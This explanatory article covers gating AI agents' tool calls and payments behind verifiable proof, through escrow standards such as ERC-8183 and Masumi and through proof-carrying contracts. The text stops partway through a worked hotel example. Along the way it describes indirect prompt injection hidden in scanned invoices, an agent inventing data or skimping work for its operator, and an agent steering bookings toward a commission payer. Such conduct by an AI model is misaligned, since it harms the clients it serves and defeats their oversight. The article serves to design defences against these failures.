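# Making AI Agents' Actions Depend on Proof of Completed Work

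## What it means to make an agent's action depend on proof

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading files, sending messages, running code or making payments. Its users mostly steer it with written instructions. Another way to control it is to put a second program, called a gate, between the agent and something it needs, such as money, a password or permission to act. The gate releases it only when the agent supplies proof that an agreed condition holds. "Proof" here can mean a mathematical proof, a signed statement, the results of software tests or an evaluator's verdict, which differ greatly in what they establish and in the resources they require.

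### An invented job

For example, a client might have 10,000 scanned invoices and want a table with one row for each, giving the supplier, date, invoice number and total. An agent run by another company offers to do the work for 200 USDC, a digital token whose issuer backs it with dollars. The two sides do not know each other. If the client pays first, the agent's operator can keep the money and deliver a useless table. If the agent delivers first, the client can keep the table and never pay. So the client hands the 200 USDC to a gate, and both sides agree on what will release it.

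The 200 USDC is the *resource*. The *contract* is the set of rules that the gate enforces, written as code or formal statements. It need not be a legal document. The contract contains a *claim*, an exact statement such as "the delivered file has 10,000 rows, and every row has a supplier, a date, a number and a total". The *proof* is whatever the agent submits to support the claim. Here the file itself is enough, because a program can check it row by row. That program is the *verifier*, and it returns accept or reject. *Release* is the step in which the gate hands over the resource.

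### Why instructions are not enough

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design that requires a checked proof before each tool call. It argues that instructions, policies and agreements are all text, and text cannot make an agent comply. If the client only writes "transcribe every invoice accurately", the agent may still make mistakes, follow instructions in something it reads while working, or be working for somebody else.

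All of this could happen in the invoice job. The agent could misread a 1 as a 7 on invoice 4,211. One scan could contain a line of pale grey type telling any AI system to e-mail the finished table to an outside address. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on markets of AI agents, describes how this attack, called indirect prompt injection, works. The attacker plants text in a source that the agent will later fetch, and the agent trusts the text and obeys it because it was trained to follow instructions. The attacker could plant that text in any of the 10,000 documents, which come from strangers. The agent may also serve its operator's interests over the client's. The operator pays for the computing, and reading 2,000 invoices and guessing the other 8,000 costs less than reading them all. The client can't see how the agent does the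 work.

Ciliberto and colleagues also consider other remedies. A person could approve every action, but that defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Developers can train models to follow human intentions, which makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Legal contracts work between people because whoever breaks one may have to pay damages. The law does not generally recognise an agent as a legal person, though the company behind it may still be liable, and damages cannot undo every harm. A lawsuit is also little threat when the job is worth 200 dollars and the client has never met the operator.

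The case for a gate is convincing only for actions that pass through it. If the agent in the invoice job also has an open internet connection, a gate on the payment won't stop it from e-mailing the client's data to the outside address. The gate can at most withhold 200 USDC after the data has been sent.

### The release rule and three questions about it

The core of every such arrangement fits on one line, with r for the resource and V for the verifier:

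> release r if and only if V(claim, proof) = accept

In "if and only if", the "only if" protects the client, who loses nothing until a proof passes, and the "if" protects the agent's operator, because the client cannot keep the money once V accepts. Both protections require the gate to have sole control of r. If the client can withdraw the 200 USDC at will, the operator has no guarantee of being paid. A working contract also needs a rule for when no acceptable proof arrives, normally a refund at a deadline, because otherwise the money would stay in the gate forever. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for escrowed jobs on the Ethereum blockchain, is one way to write such a contract in code.

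*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines a similar verification function, which takes a transaction and a proof and returns accept or reject. The allowed proofs include cryptographic proofs, hardware attestations (signed statements from a chip about what is running on it) and fraud proofs, which come with a period in which others can challenge a result. They also include the null proof, which is no evidence at all, so a verifier's acceptance means very little until one knows what kind of proof it accepted.

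Even then, three questions remain open, and a good answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

A sound verifier does not accept false claims, except with negligible probability where the proof is cryptographic. V would be unsound if the row counter in the invoice job had a bug that made it count blank lines. The agent could send 9,000 rows and 1,000 blank lines, and V would accept the false claim.

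A verifier V works on data. When a claim concerns something outside that data, V can be sound only relative to an assumption about where the data came from. For example, the contract may claim that the table matches the scans, with the proof being a signed statement from a checking service whose staff are supposed to compare the two. V checks the signature. If the staff signed without comparing them, the signature is still valid, but the claim may be false, and debugging V won't reveal the problem.

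A claim can be true even when the work isn't what the client wanted. In the earlier example of 10,000 complete rows, the agent could open no invoices and fill the file with invented suppliers and plausible amounts. Every row would have its four fields, so the claim would be true, and V would count correctly and be right to accept it. The client would have paid 200 USDC for made-up data because the claim didn't require a faithful transcription of the invoices.

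### Hashes, signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Many gates rely on a few cryptographic tools. It is easy to overestimate what these tools prove, so the descriptions below cover each tool's limits as well as its use.

A **hash** function turns a file of almost any size into a short value called its digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. If the agent changes a single figure in the table, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same digest. Finding any two inputs that share a digest would take about 2^128 runs of SHA-256. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculates that this would take the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, roughly 3.6 × 10^13 years. So if the client's digest matches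 the agent's, they hold the same file. The digest does not show who made the file or whether its figures are right.

One digest can also stand for all 10,000 scans. The client builds a Merkle tree by hashing each scan, then hashing the digests in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one digest is left. To show later that invoice 4,211 belonged to the set, the client only has to present that scan and at most 14 other digests (because 2^14 = 16,384, which is more than 10,000). This prevents later disputes about which scans the job covered.

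A **digital signature** connects data to a key. The signer creates it with a private key, which stays secret, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this property non-repudiation, since the signer cannot easily deny the signature later. If the agent signs the digest of its table together with the job number, its operator will have trouble claiming that it delivered something else. The signature shows only that someone with access to the agent's private key signed, and that could be a thief with a copy of the key. It does not show that the table is accurate, or which AI model, if any, did the work.

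A **commitment** fixes some data without revealing it. A hash of the data alone is sometimes enough, but it does not hide data that can be guessed. An invoice total below 10,000.00 has only a million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second to find the match. The usual fix is to hash the data together with a long random number. In the invoice job, the client might transcribe 100 of the invoices by hand as an answer key and send the agent a commitment to the key before work starts. After delivery, the client reveals the key and the random number, and the agent's operator hashes them again. If the result matches the commitment, the client did not change the key after seeing the table. The agent could not tune its work to those 100 invoices because it did not know which they were. The commitment does not show whether the client transcribed them correctly.

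A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. NIST distinguishes the *statement* from the public *instance* it is about and the secret *witness* that supports it. In NIST's example, the statement is that a number N is a valid RSA signing key, the instance is N, and the witness is the pair of secret primes whose product is N. Someone who knows the primes can convince others that the statement is true without revealing the primes.

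For the invoices, the agent could publish a commitment to its finished table and prove that the committed table has 10,000 complete rows. The commitment is the instance, and the table and its random number are the witness. The client then knows, before seeing any rows, that such a table exists and that the agent has it. This is useful when each side is afraid to go first. But the proof doesn't deliver the table, so the contract still has to tie payment to the handover. The statement being proved also doesn't cover the scans, so a table of invented figures would pass as easily as a real one. To include the scans, the agent would have to prove that a particular program read them and produced these rows, which is a much larger computation to prove.

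### Blockchains and smart contracts

The 200 USDC also has to be held somewhere. USDC is a token on blockchains, and a **blockchain** is a ledger copied across many computers. New transactions go into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous block's header. Altering an old entry changes its block's hash, which breaks the links from all later blocks, so the other computers detect and reject the altered version. A set procedure, the consensus model, determines which computer adds the next block.

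The ledger shows the client and the agent that the deposit took place, when it did so relative to other transactions, and that it met the network's rules, including the requirement for a valid signature from the payer. Yaga and colleagues think the popular word "immutable" is too strong and prefer "tamper evident" and "tamper resistant", because a longer competing chain can still displace the newest blocks. Most users therefore wait for several more blocks before they treat a payment as final. The ledger also can't confirm events outside the blockchain. When someone buys a physical item with cryptocurrency, for example, a sensor or a person has to report whether the seller shipped it, and either can be wrong.

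A **smart contract** is code, with its data, stored on a blockchain. Users call it by sending transactions, and the network's computers run it and must all reach the same result. It can receive money and send it under its own rules, so it can act as the gate for the invoice job without either side, or a bank, holding the 200 USDC. Running the contract shows only that the code ran as written, so it will pay for 10,000 rows of made-up data if its rules accept them.

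A smart contract must produce identical results on every computer that runs it, so it cannot fetch a web page or open the client's folder of scans, since different computers might then read different things. Outside facts have to arrive as input, and a service that supplies them is an **oracle**. Computation is also expensive on a public network such as Ethereum, where the sender pays for it and each call has a limit. Reading 10,000 images there would be impractical, so the smart contract would store digests and check something short, such as a signature or a compact proof.

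Tomašev and colleagues run into this limit in their plan for agent markets. They want smart contracts to validate finished tasks automatically, and to block payment and trigger oversight when a check fails. They concede that for complex work a smart contract cannot judge the meaning of what it receives, so they propose an AI judge as the oracle. The judge would read the output and the contract's constraints and return pass or fail. A footnote adds that someone would then have to protect the judge from manipulation. This moves the problem of trust to the judge without making it easier to solve.

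If both sides trust a payment company, its server can hold the 200 dollars and apply the same rule without a blockchain. A blockchain is worth the trouble when they have no such company or do not want to use one.

### What a gate can hold, and when it acts

A gate can hold back anything that a program controls, not only money. The table below extends the invoice job to other cases, and all the claims in it are invented.

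| Resource | What the gate controls | A claim the agent might have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The 200 USDC | The table passes the agreed check |
| Credential | The access key to the client's scans | The agent runs on a machine that cannot send files elsewhere |
| Document | The client's list of suppliers' bank details | The supplier asked about appears on one of the invoices |
| Tool call | Each entry into the client's accounting system | The amount equals the one in the accepted table |
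| Right to merge or deploy code | Write access to the client's software | The new import script passes every test |

These resources differ in how far a mistaken release can be undone. A refund can sometimes repair a wrong payment, but nobody can undo the disclosure once the wrong person has read a document, and an access key keeps working until someone cancels it. It can therefore be safer to keep the resource inside the gate and let the agent only request its use. Ciliberto and colleagues treat a traveller's passport this way. The gate can send the passport to the approved consulate, and the agent never receives its contents.

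Most rows in the table concern *permission before an action*, while the top one concerns *payment after it*. Before an action there is no result to inspect, so the claim has to be about what the action would do, and a proof of it is only as good as the tool description it relies on. The advantage is that a rejection prevents the harm altogether. With payment, the work already exists and the verifier can examine it, which is usually easier. But the gate doesn't control how the agent produced that work. An agent that leaked half the invoices while producing a perfect table would still receive its 200 USDC, unless the claim also covered leaks.

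Mistakes also affect different people. A gate that wrongly blocks permission stalls the job, while one that wrongly blocks payment leaves the operator unpaid for a finished table.

Permission need not involve proof. Xia and colleagues define a permission function, separate from their verification function, that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain and returns allow or deny. It covers rules such as spending limits and expiry dates for keys. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar based on roles. An agent registers as, say, a data analyst, and the market's software uses that role to limit which services the agent may call and which database tables it may query. Such rules are useful and take few resources to enforce, but they don't check the agent's work, so an authorised agent could still post 10,000 invented totals to the client's accounts.

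### Older forms of the idea

Escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has performed, is much older than computers. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, wanted to build such terms into machines. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo (1997) called the vending machine the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. It takes coins and gives out goods at the displayed price, and it is safe enough as long as the till contains less money than it would cost to break in. The same test is still sensible for deciding how much money a gate should hold. Szabo also imagined a car bought on credit whose digital keys return to the bank if the owner stops paying, though he noted that the car shouldn't be switched off at 75 miles an hour. Bitcoin later added an instruction, proposed in 2014, that keeps money unspendable until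 a set time, to support escrow and time-locked refunds.

The other source of the idea is operating systems, which have always had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. In 1966, Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that a program must hold before it can use a file or a device. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called for a component that checks every access, that no program can bypass or alter, and that is small enough for people to examine completely. Ciliberto and colleagues cite both. The work closest to theirs is George Necula's 1997 proposal that whoever supplies a program should attach a formal proof of its safety, which the recipient checks before running it. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking it is comparatively easy, so the side asking for permission does the harder work.

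## How an escrow contract holds and releases payment

In the invoice job, the client would prefer to pay after receiving the work, and the agent's operator would prefer to deliver it after being paid. This is a case of the *fair-exchange problem*, in which two parties each hold something the other wants and need a procedure that ends with either both items changing hands or neither. A procedure is strictly fair if it guarantees each party this outcome no matter how the other behaves.

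Two parties can't achieve strict fairness just by sending each other messages. Suppose they take turns sending pieces of the table and pieces of the payment until each has everything. Each message benefits only its recipient, so at some point one side has enough and the other does not, and the first can stop there. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999) that a strictly fair procedure could be used to make computers agree on a value even when messages can take arbitrarily long and one computer may crash. Computer scientists had known since 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee such agreement, so strict fairness requires a third party that both sides trust.

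A smart contract can be that third party for the money, but not for the table, which stays on somebody's computer. The contract cannot read the table or hand it over. Most of the weaknesses described below come from this limitation.

### Payment protocols that do not check delivery

Some of the best-known payment software for agents doesn't attempt fair exchange. One example is x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that revives a little-used web status code, 402 ("Payment Required"). When an agent requests something, the server replies with that code and a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The protocol doesn't check whether the server's response matches the request. RNWY, a site that lists registered agents, describes x402 as a way to make any web service pay-per-request, with no accounts or subscriptions.

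This hardly matters for small purchases. If the operator charged 0.02 USDC per invoice through x402, the client could check each row as it arrived and stop buying after the first bad one. With a single x402 payment of 200 USDC, the client would pay for the whole table in advance.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with authorisation. The user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, and the merchant can later use it to show that the user approved the purchase. TodayOnChain, a news aggregator, points out that this proves someone approved the purchase, but not that the buyer got what they paid for. If a client received a table of invented suppliers, AP2's records would mostly help the seller.

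### The states of an ERC-8183 job

Under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed Ethereum standard, an escrow contract holds the client's money until a named evaluator approves the work. Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for agents, developed the standard with the Ethereum Foundation, according to MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce*. It dates from February 2026 and is still a draft, so its rules can change.

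Each job has a *client*, a *provider* (here the agent's operator) and an *evaluator*. The contract identifies each of them only by a blockchain address. A job is always in one of six states.

| State | In the invoice job | Who can move the job on |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The job exists but the contract holds no money | The client, by funding or cancelling it |
| Funded | The contract holds 200 USDC | The provider, by submitting work; the evaluator, by rejecting; anyone, after expiry |
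| Submitted | The provider has registered its table | The evaluator, by completing or rejecting; anyone, after expiry |
| Completed | The provider has its payment | Nobody |
| Rejected | The client has its money back, or cancelled before paying | Nobody |
| Expired | The deadline passed and the client has its money back | Nobody |

The client starts by calling `createJob` with an evaluator, an expiry time and a description of the work. It can name the provider then or later with `setProvider`, for instance after collecting bids. It must name an evaluator at the start, and no function lets anyone replace the evaluator later. A call to `setBudget` records the price. The client then calls `fund`, which moves the 200 USDC from its account into the contract. The client can cancel before funding the job but can't withdraw on its own afterwards, which is meant to protect a provider who has started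 work.

When the table is ready, the provider calls `submit` with a 32-byte value, normally the table's hash. The evaluator then calls either `complete`, which pays the provider, or `reject`, which refunds the client. The evaluator can also reject a funded job before any submission, for example if the provider says it is giving up. If the job is still funded or submitted at the expiry time, `claimRefund` becomes available. Crapis and colleagues recommend letting anyone call it. The refund goes to the client whoever calls it, so the client doesn't have to be online at the deadline.

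The description may contain the sentence about 10,000 rows with four fields each, but the contract never acts on it. In the release rule, the verifier V checks only that the job is in the Submitted state and that the evaluator's address called `complete`. The proof is therefore a signed verdict supporting the claim that the evaluator approved the job. Checking the rows and invoices is left to the evaluator, which could be a person, an AI model or another smart contract, such as one that approves only after verifying a zero-knowledge proof. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can complete or reject jobs as it likes, and that the standard provides no way to appeal.

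### Who receives the 200 USDC

Suppose the platform charges 2% and the evaluator 1%. The reference code, the sample implementation that Crapis and colleagues print below their rules, measures fees in hundredths of a percent, so these become 200 and 100:

> platform's fee = 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 USDC
>
> evaluator's fee = 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 USDC
>
> provider's payment = 200 − 4 − 2 = 194 USDC

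If the evaluator rejects the work, or the job expires, the client gets the full 200 USDC back and the contract pays nobody else. (Whoever sends each transaction also pays the network for it, unless another party covers that cost.)

The evaluator earns 2 USDC for approving the table and nothing for rejecting it. That is a poor incentive for a judge, though the amount here is small. The evaluator's fee appears only in the reference code. The written rules mention just an optional platform fee, so other implementations could pay the evaluator for either verdict. They would then have to decide who pays that fee when the client gets a refund.

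The fee also limits how much checking anyone can expect. Two USDC for 10,000 invoices is 0.0002 USDC each, which might cover running a quick program or checking a small sample, but not reading every scan carefully. The problem is worse for smaller jobs. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for Ethereum developers, the developers of one test deployment reported in May 2026 that they had switched from a percentage to a fixed fee per evaluation. Another participant noted that 0.5% of a 1 USDC job left the evaluator with almost nothing.

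The 194 USDC is not guaranteed, because the reference code reads the fee rates when the evaluator completes the job, and an administrator can change them while the work is under way. The only cap is that the two fees together cannot exceed 100%. A provider would want the rates fixed in the job before starting work.

### What hooks can block

A job can have a *hook*, an extra smart contract that adds its own rules. The main contract calls the hook before and after each step. If the first call fails, the step does not happen. If the second call fails, the network undoes the whole transaction, including any payment made in it. A hook can, for example, reject providers with a bad reputation or check that a winning bidder signed the bid.

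Under the written rules, hooks can block `setProvider`, `setBudget`, `fund`, `submit`, `complete` and `reject`. They can't block `claimRefund`, because the contract never calls the hook there. If they could, a faulty hook could block the evaluator's approval and rejection as well as the refund, trapping the 200 USDC in the contract forever. The worst a hook can do to the escrowed money is delay the refund until expiry.

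This exit helps only the client, who also picks the hook. A dishonest client could choose a hook that fails whenever the evaluator calls `complete`. The provider would deliver the table, the evaluator would be unable to approve it, and the client would get back 200 USDC at expiry. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to audit their hooks, but the provider has at least as much reason to do so. The reference code reduces the danger by accepting only hooks on a list that an administrator controls. But it also lets an administrator replace the contract's program, including the refund function, so an administrator could still block refunds even though a hook cannot.

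A hook can also move money out of the escrow's protection. In one example from Crapis and colleagues, a client hires an agent to swap one token for another, say 10,000 USDC for DAI, another dollar token. When the client funds the job, the hook forwards the client's 10,000 USDC to the provider as working capital. The provider must deposit the DAI with the hook before it can submit, and the buyer receives the DAI when the evaluator marks the job complete.

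This works if everyone acts honestly. But if the provider never submits, `claimRefund` returns only the service fee, because the 10,000 USDC was never in the main contract. If the provider submits and the evaluator rejects the work, the hook returns the DAI to the provider. None of the example's recovery steps returns the client's capital, so a dishonest provider gains more by failing the job than by finishing it. Anyone building on this example would need to require a deposit from the provider or keep the capital under the hook's control during the swap.

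### Where the rules and the code disagree

The written rules of ERC-8183 and its printed reference code differ on how the parties agree on a price. Under the rules, either the client or the provider may call `setBudget`. When the client calls `fund`, it must state the amount it expects to pay, and the contract rejects the call if the recorded price is different. In the code, only the provider may call `setBudget`, and `fund` takes no expected amount to check against the recorded price.

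Together these two changes could let the provider overcharge the client. The provider sets the price at 200 USDC, waits for the client to send the `fund` transaction, and gets a second `setBudget` call, with a price of 2,000 USDC, processed first. The `fund` call then takes 2,000 USDC from the client. Acting on a transaction that is still waiting in the queue is called front-running. The money is in escrow, so the evaluator could still reject the job and return the money to the client. But an evaluator who checks only the table may approve the job without noticing that the price has changed.

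The client's one other defence is the allowance, which is the most USDC that an account's owner lets a contract take from the account. If the client allows exactly 200 USDC, the inflated payment fails. A client who sets an unlimited allowance to avoid approving every job separately loses this protection.

The mismatch also breaks the examples. In both the token swap and a bidding example, the client calls `setBudget`, but the printed code would reject that call. The bidding example also needs the hook to check the winner's signature during `setProvider`, but the printed `setProvider` never calls the hook. A second copy of the standard, on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, contains the same rules and code.

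yongqjn (2026), in *feat*, a proposed change to the project's files, acknowledges the drift and would rewrite the rules so that only the provider sets the price. The version of `fund` in the project's own repository already takes an expected amount, so the listing in the standard is out of date on the more dangerous point. The proposal would remove the listing and link to the maintained source. It was still open in June 2026, and until something like it goes through, a developer who copies the printed code gets the version without the check.

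### What the submitted hash settles

The 32 bytes the provider submits are useful in a dispute. If the client complains that the table has only 9,000 rows, the evaluator can hash the file the client received and compare the result with those bytes. A match means this is the file the provider submitted, and the provider can't later swap in a better one. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread, whose company attaches hashes of the input and output to every run of its AI model, also says that once the hashes match, the two sides can only argue about the quality of the work.

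Quality is almost all that matters for the invoice job. The contract also doesn't check that the 32 bytes are a hash of anything, so a provider could submit random bytes and move the job to Submitted.

The hash also does not deliver the file. A provider could register the hash, show the table to the evaluator and never send it to the client. If the evaluator approves on quality alone, the provider gets 194 USDC and the client gets only the 32-byte hash. The evaluator therefore has to confirm both that the table is good and that the client has it or can get it. ERC-8183 has no separate step for delivery, so the parties need to write delivery into the description and choose an evaluator who will check for it.

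### When the evaluator does nothing

If the provider delivers a perfect table two days before expiry but the evaluator's server is down for a week, anyone can trigger the refund at the deadline. The client then gets its 200 USDC back and probably has the table too, while the provider isn't paid for the computing it did, even though nobody broke a rule.

In this design, a lack of response always favours the client. A client can exploit this by choosing an evaluator it knows to be slow, or by setting an expiry date that leaves no time for evaluation. The provider's best protection is to check the evaluator and the expiry date before starting work, though delivering early also helps.

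The printed code also leaves the outcome open after the deadline, because `complete` keeps working until someone claims the refund. An evaluator who is an hour late can still pay the provider, and the client can still take the money back, so the outcome depends on which transaction the network processes first. According to yongqjn, the repository's code has a grace period for evaluation, and a submitted job becomes refundable only after that period ends. This gives a slow evaluator more time, but the provider still goes unpaid if the evaluator never responds.

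An honest evaluator may also have to choose between giving a verdict it can't support and paying a penalty. In the *ERC-8183* thread, developers discuss a test job, job #3, in which the evaluator reported its confidence as "insufficient" but called `complete` anyway. Evaluators in that deployment put down a deposit and lose some of it if they let a job expire. One developer suggested letting evaluators abstain or pass the job to somebody else. The current draft allows neither, and a verdict of "I can't tell" looks the same as approval on the blockchain.

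### When the client is the evaluator

ERC-8183 explicitly allows the client to name itself as evaluator, for jobs where no third party is available. The provider then has almost no protection. The client can wait for the table, save a copy, call `reject` and get the 200 USDC back. As evaluator, it can also reject once the job is funded, even before the provider submits anything. Crapis and colleagues' assurance that the client cannot withdraw on its own after funding doesn't hold in this case.

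The escrow still helps the provider a little, by showing that the client has the money and by keeping the rejection on a public record that future providers can read. Otherwise the arrangement is the same as delivering first and hoping to be paid. The provider could hold the table back until the client approves, but then the client would have to pay before seeing it, which is the fair-exchange problem again.

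Checking that the client and evaluator have different addresses is not enough to show that they are independent, because a client can create a second address in seconds and appoint it as the evaluator. The provider needs an evaluator that it already knows, or one with a reputation or a deposit to lose.

### Masumi's escrow pays unless the buyer objects

Masumi is an escrow system for agents priced in ADA, the currency of the Cardano blockchain. In Masumi's *Payment Smart Contract*, the buyer locks money in the contract, the agent does the work, and the seller posts a hash of the result. After a set *unlock time*, the seller can withdraw the payment without anyone's approval.

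A dissatisfied buyer must ask for a refund before the unlock time. If the seller does not respond within three days, the buyer can take the money back. If the seller refuses, the dispute goes to three administrators, any two of whom can send the money to either side. Masumi's protocol fee is 5%, so the seller would receive 190 of the 200 USDC for the invoice job, and the protocol would receive 10, or the equivalent amounts in ADA.

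| Event | ERC-8183 with the fees above | Masumi |
|---|---|---|
| Good work, and everyone acts on time | Provider gets 194 | Seller gets 190 |
| Good work, and nobody reviews it | Client gets 200 back | Seller gets 190 |
| Bad work, and nobody reviews it | Client gets 200 back | Seller gets 190 |
| The reviewing side objects and the seller disagrees | The evaluator's rejection is final | Two of three administrators decide |

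As in ERC-8183, the hash lets the buyer and the administrators tell exactly which file the seller stands behind. It doesn't prove that the service did the work, although Masumi's documentation says it does. The seller computes the hash from whatever file it chooses, and none of the contract's seven actions examines the result, so even an empty file would be accepted. The buyer's protection is the chance to object, which depends on the time between delivery and unlocking. A buyer whose software checks the table within minutes is fairly safe, but one who opens the file a month later will already have paid for it.

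Masumi's rule has the advantage of needing a judge only when the two sides disagree, whereas ERC-8183 needs one for every job, even when the client is satisfied. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread asked why the client cannot release the funds itself, which would be faster and more private in the usual case of no dispute. Letting the client pay early would not hurt the provider, and the client would only be giving up its own money. The evaluator would lose a fee, but for work it no longer has to do.

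### Paying in instalments

A pending extension of ERC-8183 would let the contract release the money in parts. The cryptocurrency company OKX, which has joined the standard as a co-author, proposes this in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, and yongqjn's proposed change contains the code. The provider could claim part of the payment while the job is still funded, and the client or the evaluator could approve the claim. The client could also release part of the money directly, without waiting for the evaluator.

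In each claim, the provider states the total earned so far. Suppose the agent delivers the invoices in ten batches of 1,000, with each batch worth 20 USDC. After the fourth batch, the provider claims a total of 80 USDC. The contract has already paid 60, so it pays out another 20, less any fees. Sending the same claim again earns nothing, because the total is still 80. If the job then expires, the client gets back the remaining 120 USDC.

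Paying batch by batch reduces what either side can gain by cheating, though it doesn't make the exchange strictly fair. A client who takes a batch and refuses to pay gets 1,000 rows for free instead of 10,000, and the provider can stop work at once. This suits jobs like this one, where every batch has some value of its own, but it would help much less with software that is useless until the last part works.

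### Use so far

Several groups have built or announced versions of ERC-8183. Developers ran small jobs between themselves on a test network in spring 2026, including one described in the *ERC-8183* thread with a budget of 1 USDC. One of the developers later congratulated another participant in the thread on the "first production ERC-8183 deployment we're aware of". World Chain, a blockchain that can check whether an account belongs to a real person, announced in March that it was adopting the standard, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*. OKX plans to make its own payment system an implementation of the standard.

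None of these announcements gives the number of completed jobs or the amount of money in escrow. RNWY advertises more than 150,000 registered agents, but registering an agent doesn't mean that anybody has hired it. Even a count of completed jobs on the blockchain could mislead, because a client could build up a record of successful jobs by paying itself for imaginary work. yongqjn found that the repository's code stopped a client from naming itself as provider when it created a job, but not when it added the provider later. The proposed change closes that gap, but a client with two addresses can still pay itself and lose only the fees.

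## Requiring a checked proof before each action

An escrow contract checks only the finished work, so it can't stop an agent from leaking the client's scans while doing it. Preventing that requires a gate that checks each of the agent's tool calls before it runs. The gate can require a formal proof that the call follows the agreed rules. A formal proof is a mathematical argument detailed enough for a program to check every step.

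### Proofs supplied by the untrusted side

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, Necula's 1997 proposal in which the supplier of a program proves it safe and the recipient only checks the proof. The recipient also decides what the supplier must prove. It takes a safety policy, for example that the program never reads memory outside its own area, and computes a statement that is true only if this particular program is safe. An unsigned set of notes titled *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a demonstration on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to select network traffic. The system checked the proof in milliseconds when it loaded a filter, and the filter could then run without an interpreter supervising it.

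In 1999, Appel and Felten applied the same division of work to access requests, under the name proof-carrying authentication. Suppose the client's server lets the finance director read the invoices, along with anyone the director authorises and anyone those people authorise in turn. The agent would submit the signed authorisations that lead from the director to itself, with a proof that together they give it access under the policy. The server doesn't have to search for this chain, which the agent can find more easily because it holds the authorisations.

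*Proof-Carrying Smart Contracts*, by Dickerson, Gazzillo and colleagues, proposes something similar for changes to a smart contract. Each new version would need a proof that it still meets a fixed specification, and the blockchain's computers would check that proof. This would help with ERC-8183's reference code, which lets an administrator replace the whole program, including the refund function. If the specification guaranteed a refund after expiry, the blockchain would reject any version that removed that guarantee. An administrator could still change anything the specification didn't cover.

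### What a proof-carrying contract contains

Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for every tool call. Their gate, the Airlock, runs the agent in a sandbox and holds the money, documents and passwords that the contract covers. The agent still chooses its actions one at a time, can change its plan after each result, and never has to prove anything about the plan as a whole.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three clauses must hold throughout:

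- Spending commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 EUR.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. (The ratings come from an AI model and prompt that both sides fix at signing.)
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.

The Airlock also holds 300 EUR in a separate escrow. The agency receives it once all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 EUR back.

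To make this checkable, the parties need a formal description of the system. A *state*, written s, lists what the tools would report at one moment, such as the amount committed, the bookings, the ratings, the recipients of the passport and the visa's status. The clauses are a condition C on states:

> C(s): spent ≤ 2,000, and the passport's recipients ⊆ {consulate}, and rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

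The agent may see only part of the state, called its *view* and written View(s). In the travel contract, the view includes the task records and messages but not the contents of the passport.

Each tool T also needs a *model*, D_T(i, s, s′), which gives every state s′ that could occur while the tool runs with input i from state s. The model has to cover states partway through the call, failures, and changes that other people make in the meantime. In a simple model of booking Hotel Aurora for 900 EUR, either the hotel refuses and the records stay the same, or the records gain a booking and the amount committed rises by 900 EUR. A model must include every possible outcome, but it may also include outcomes that never happen.

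The last part is a *control step*, which only the Airlock can run. It starts the contract, watches for the deadline or a visa refusal, and carries out the refund.

### The claim behind each call

The Airlock writes the claim for each call itself. If the agent could choose the claim, it could submit a correct proof that 2 + 2 = 4 and then send the passport anywhere. Ciliberto and colleagues call this claim the call's *obligation*. For a tool T, an input i and a view v, it is:

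> Obl_T(i, v) holds if and only if, for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s),
>
> (1) D_T(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
>
> (2) C(s′) holds for every s′ with D_T(i, s, s′).

In words, the call must be possible in every state the agent cannot rule out, and it must keep the clauses whatever happens.

Condition (2), that every outcome keeps the clauses, is the main safeguard. Condition (1) is needed because condition (2) would be trivially true if the model listed no outcomes for a call, and the agent could then run a call whose effects nobody had described. "Possible" means only that the model covers the call, so the hotel might still never reply.

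The phrase "cannot rule out" matters when the view hides something relevant. Suppose the travel agent couldn't see how much it had committed so far. It would know only that the total was at most 2,000 EUR. Since it couldn't rule out a total of exactly 2,000, it couldn't justify a booking for even 1 EUR. Hiding information can protect privacy, but it can also stop an honest agent from working.

### Two hotels, a false address and a payment

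Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with an agent that puts the agency's interests ahead of the family's. Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it for the first night at 260 EUR. Belvedere has no recorded rating, so the obligation is false and a sound checker won't accept any proof of it. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the recorded 5 instead of repeating the assessment.

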